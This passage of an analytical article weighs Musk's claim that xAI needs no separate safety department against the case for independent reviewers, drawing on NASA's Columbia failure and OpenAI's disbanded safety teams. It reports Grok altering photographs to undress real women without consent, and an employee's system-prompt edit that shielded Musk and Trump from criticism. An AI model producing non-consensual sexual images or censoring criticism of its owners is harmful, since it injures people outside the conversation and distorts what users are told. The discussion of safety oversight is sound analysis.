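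The argument fails when the user's freedom harms someone else. If Grok agrees to undress a woman in a photograph, she loses control over how thousands of strangers see her, though she never took part in the conversation, while a refusal would only deny the man who asked a picture. She may also stop posting, which would limit her speech too. Musk's AI company accepts this much, saying in a November 2026 statement that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place in Grok.

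Help with weapons is an even clearer case. Working instructions for growing a pathogen add almost nothing to public debate, and a company can't take them back once the wrong person has read them. The hard cases are questions that a microbiology student and an attacker might both ask. Those require careful tests and well-written rules, which is work for a safety team.

Much safety work, such as measuring how well a model answers virology questions or recording who changed a system prompt, removes no speech. An opponent of censorship also had good reason to want a reviewer at xAI. The employee's edit of February 2025, which shielded Musk and Donald Trump from criticism, was probably the clearest case of political censorship in Grok's record, and a second person with the power to reject changes would very likely have stopped it.

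### "Everyone's job is safety"

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, posted quotations from Field's article on X without comment. Musk replied that at xAI "everyone's job is safety", and that safety was "not some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He added that neither Tesla nor SpaceX had a safety team, and that they made the safest car and the safest rocket. He also wrote that NASA trusted SpaceX's Dragon capsule more than any other spacecraft to carry astronauts.

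Mowshowitz called the statements about the two companies plainly false, pointing out that Tesla has an Environmental, Health and Safety team and that SpaceX has teams for flight safety and mission assurance. The Tesla example is weaker, because a team with that name deals largely with factories and staff, and Musk may have meant only that no separate team looks after the safety of the cars. His statement is harder to defend for SpaceX, which has had a vice-president for build and flight reliability for years. William Gerstenmaier, who took that job in 2021, had previously run human spaceflight at NASA.

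Whether Tesla makes the safest car depends on the measure. Its cars have done well in American government crash tests, but those tests rate cars on a scale of up to five stars rather than ranking them. Mowshowitz checked the claim by asking four chatbots. Three, including Grok, chose Mazda and one chose Volvo, but their answers are weak evidence of which car is safest.

Musk has a stronger case with Dragon. When NASA decided in 2024 that Boeing's Starliner was too risky to bring home the two astronauts it had carried to the space station, they returned on a Dragon. But this example works against his argument, because NASA's trust in Dragon rests partly on separate reviewers with the power to reject it. NASA's own engineers and safety staff examined Dragon before the agency certified it in 2020 for regular flights with astronauts.

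The safety of a product is also different from the safety of the people who build it. Claims Journal notes that in 2023 Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries to SpaceX workers, including amputations and one death. Some employees blamed a lax safety culture and Musk's sense of urgency. SpaceX has defended its record and says it provides extensive safety training. The injuries make SpaceX a poor example of a company where everybody looks after safety, though they don't show that its rockets are dangerous.

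Even if Musk had been right about both companies, the comparison with xAI would be loose. The American government licenses rocket launches and can force carmakers to recall cars, but no outside body had to approve a new version of Grok. SpaceX also loses money, in public view, when a rocket explodes, so its engineers have strong reasons to prevent it. When Grok altered photographs to undress people, it harmed strangers, and the app rose in the charts.

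Musk has also defended Grok by pointing to its results. In a deposition for his lawsuit against OpenAI, he said that ChatGPT had been linked to suicides and Grok had not, according to Bizz Buzz's *Musk attacks OpenAI's safety record in deposition, defends xAI's Grok* (2026). It is fair to ask about results, and OpenAI does face lawsuits over alleged harm to users' mental health. But more than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week, while about 117 million use Grok every month. Even if the two were equally safe, ChatGPT would be linked to more suicides because it has so many more users.

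### The case for doing without a safety department

Musk could have made a stronger argument than the one he posted by pointing out that the engineer who makes a change usually knows the most about it and can fix a fault immediately, while a separate team may not hear about the change until the work is finished. He could have added that having a safety department may lead other staff to treat safety as somebody else's problem.

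Separate safety teams can be powerless too, as Musk said. X formally had the kind of team that critics wanted xAI to have, but managers ignored its warnings.

*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports testimony from Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI in 2024 after it disbanded her team, which worked on readiness for very advanced AI. OpenAI shut down another safety group, the Super Alignment team, in the same period. Campbell said the company had become more focused on products over time. Having a safety team does not guarantee safety if the company can close it when it becomes inconvenient.

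But employees who share responsibility for safety also need a way to act on it. In Toyota's factories, any worker who sees a fault can pull a cord to call for help, and the line stops if nobody can fix the problem in time. The system works because workers have the cord and managers don't punish them for pulling it. The equivalent at xAI would be a rule letting any engineer hold back a release, with time set aside for testing and some protection for engineers who used the rule.

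On the podcast that Mowshowitz reviewed, Musk said he liked meetings in which the people below his direct reports speak to him directly, without preparing. That can bring him bad news that a manager would prefer to hide. But he also said that he sets deadlines he expects to miss half the time. On such a schedule, an engineer who stops to run another test makes the whole team late, and the second source's advice about "shutting up" suggests that the delay might be unwelcome.

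### The case for independent reviewers

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is a good test of both positions, because NASA had a safety organisation and it failed. During the launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. Hot gas entered the damaged wing as the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere, and all seven astronauts died.

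The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report that August partly supports Musk's complaint, because it described something close to a department that reassured people and had little power. The board found that NASA's safety staff attended meetings during the flight but were passive, and that they gave worried engineers no other way to be heard. They also depended for money on the shuttle programme, whose work they were supposed to check.

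The board recommended that NASA strengthen its weak safety organisation rather than abolish the safety staff and tell everyone to be careful. It called for an independent technical authority that would set the requirements and decide on any exceptions. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for costs or schedules.

A reviewer's independence matters because people tend to miss the same things for the same reasons. Suppose an engineer and a reviewer each miss one serious fault in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, one fault in 25 gets past both. If the reviewer works for the same manager, wants the same launch date and fears the same owner, the share that gets past both rises towards one in five, and the second check adds little.

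NASA could spend months preparing a shuttle flight, while xAI might change a system prompt several times in a week, so a board of independent experts can't meet to review every new line. But a company can match the check to the risk. A colleague's review and automatic tests might be enough for a small edit, while a new model or a tool that alters photographs of real people should need approval from somebody who doesn't answer to the product team.

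Independent reviewers also have drawbacks. They can block good features out of caution, since people will blame them for a disaster but rarely for a delay. An owner who controls the company can also replace them if he dislikes their decisions. Nobody at xAI could have been fully independent of Musk, which is one reason outside tests and regulators matter more there than at a company where power is more divided.

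### What the reply left out

Mowshowitz noticed that Musk had not addressed the claim that engineers pushed changes straight to production. Musk also didn't say whether anyone at xAI still had safety as a main job, which is possible without a safety department. His silence doesn't confirm the claims, because people rarely answer every point in a short post on X. But he could have corrected the production claim most easily, by describing how xAI approved a release.

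Mowshowitz pointed out that the reply also raises an awkward question: if safety departments are fake, was xAI's own small team in 2025 fake too? If the team's risk framework and model cards were serious work, xAI lost something when the people behind them left.

Musk's testimony in the OpenAI case suggests that he had paid little attention to such documents. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that he did not know what "safety cards" were, although his own AI company issues them. He may just not have recognised the term, since xAI calls them model cards. OpenAI's lawyer also confronted him about calling OpenAI's safety team "jackasses". That seems consistent with his reply to Mowshowitz, but he may have meant only particular people at a rival he was suing.

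Musk was more candid about the safety risk of running xAI for profit. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that William Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, got him to agree that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk". When Savitt then asked whether xAI suffered from that risk, Musk answered, "Yes." A company that accepts that it has this risk has a reason to make someone responsible for resisting commercial pressure.

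xAI seems to have thought so too, at least in its recruitment. It was advertising safety jobs in the same weeks that Musk called safety departments fake. He did not explain what those new employees would be able to do if everybody else at the company wanted to go ahead with a release.
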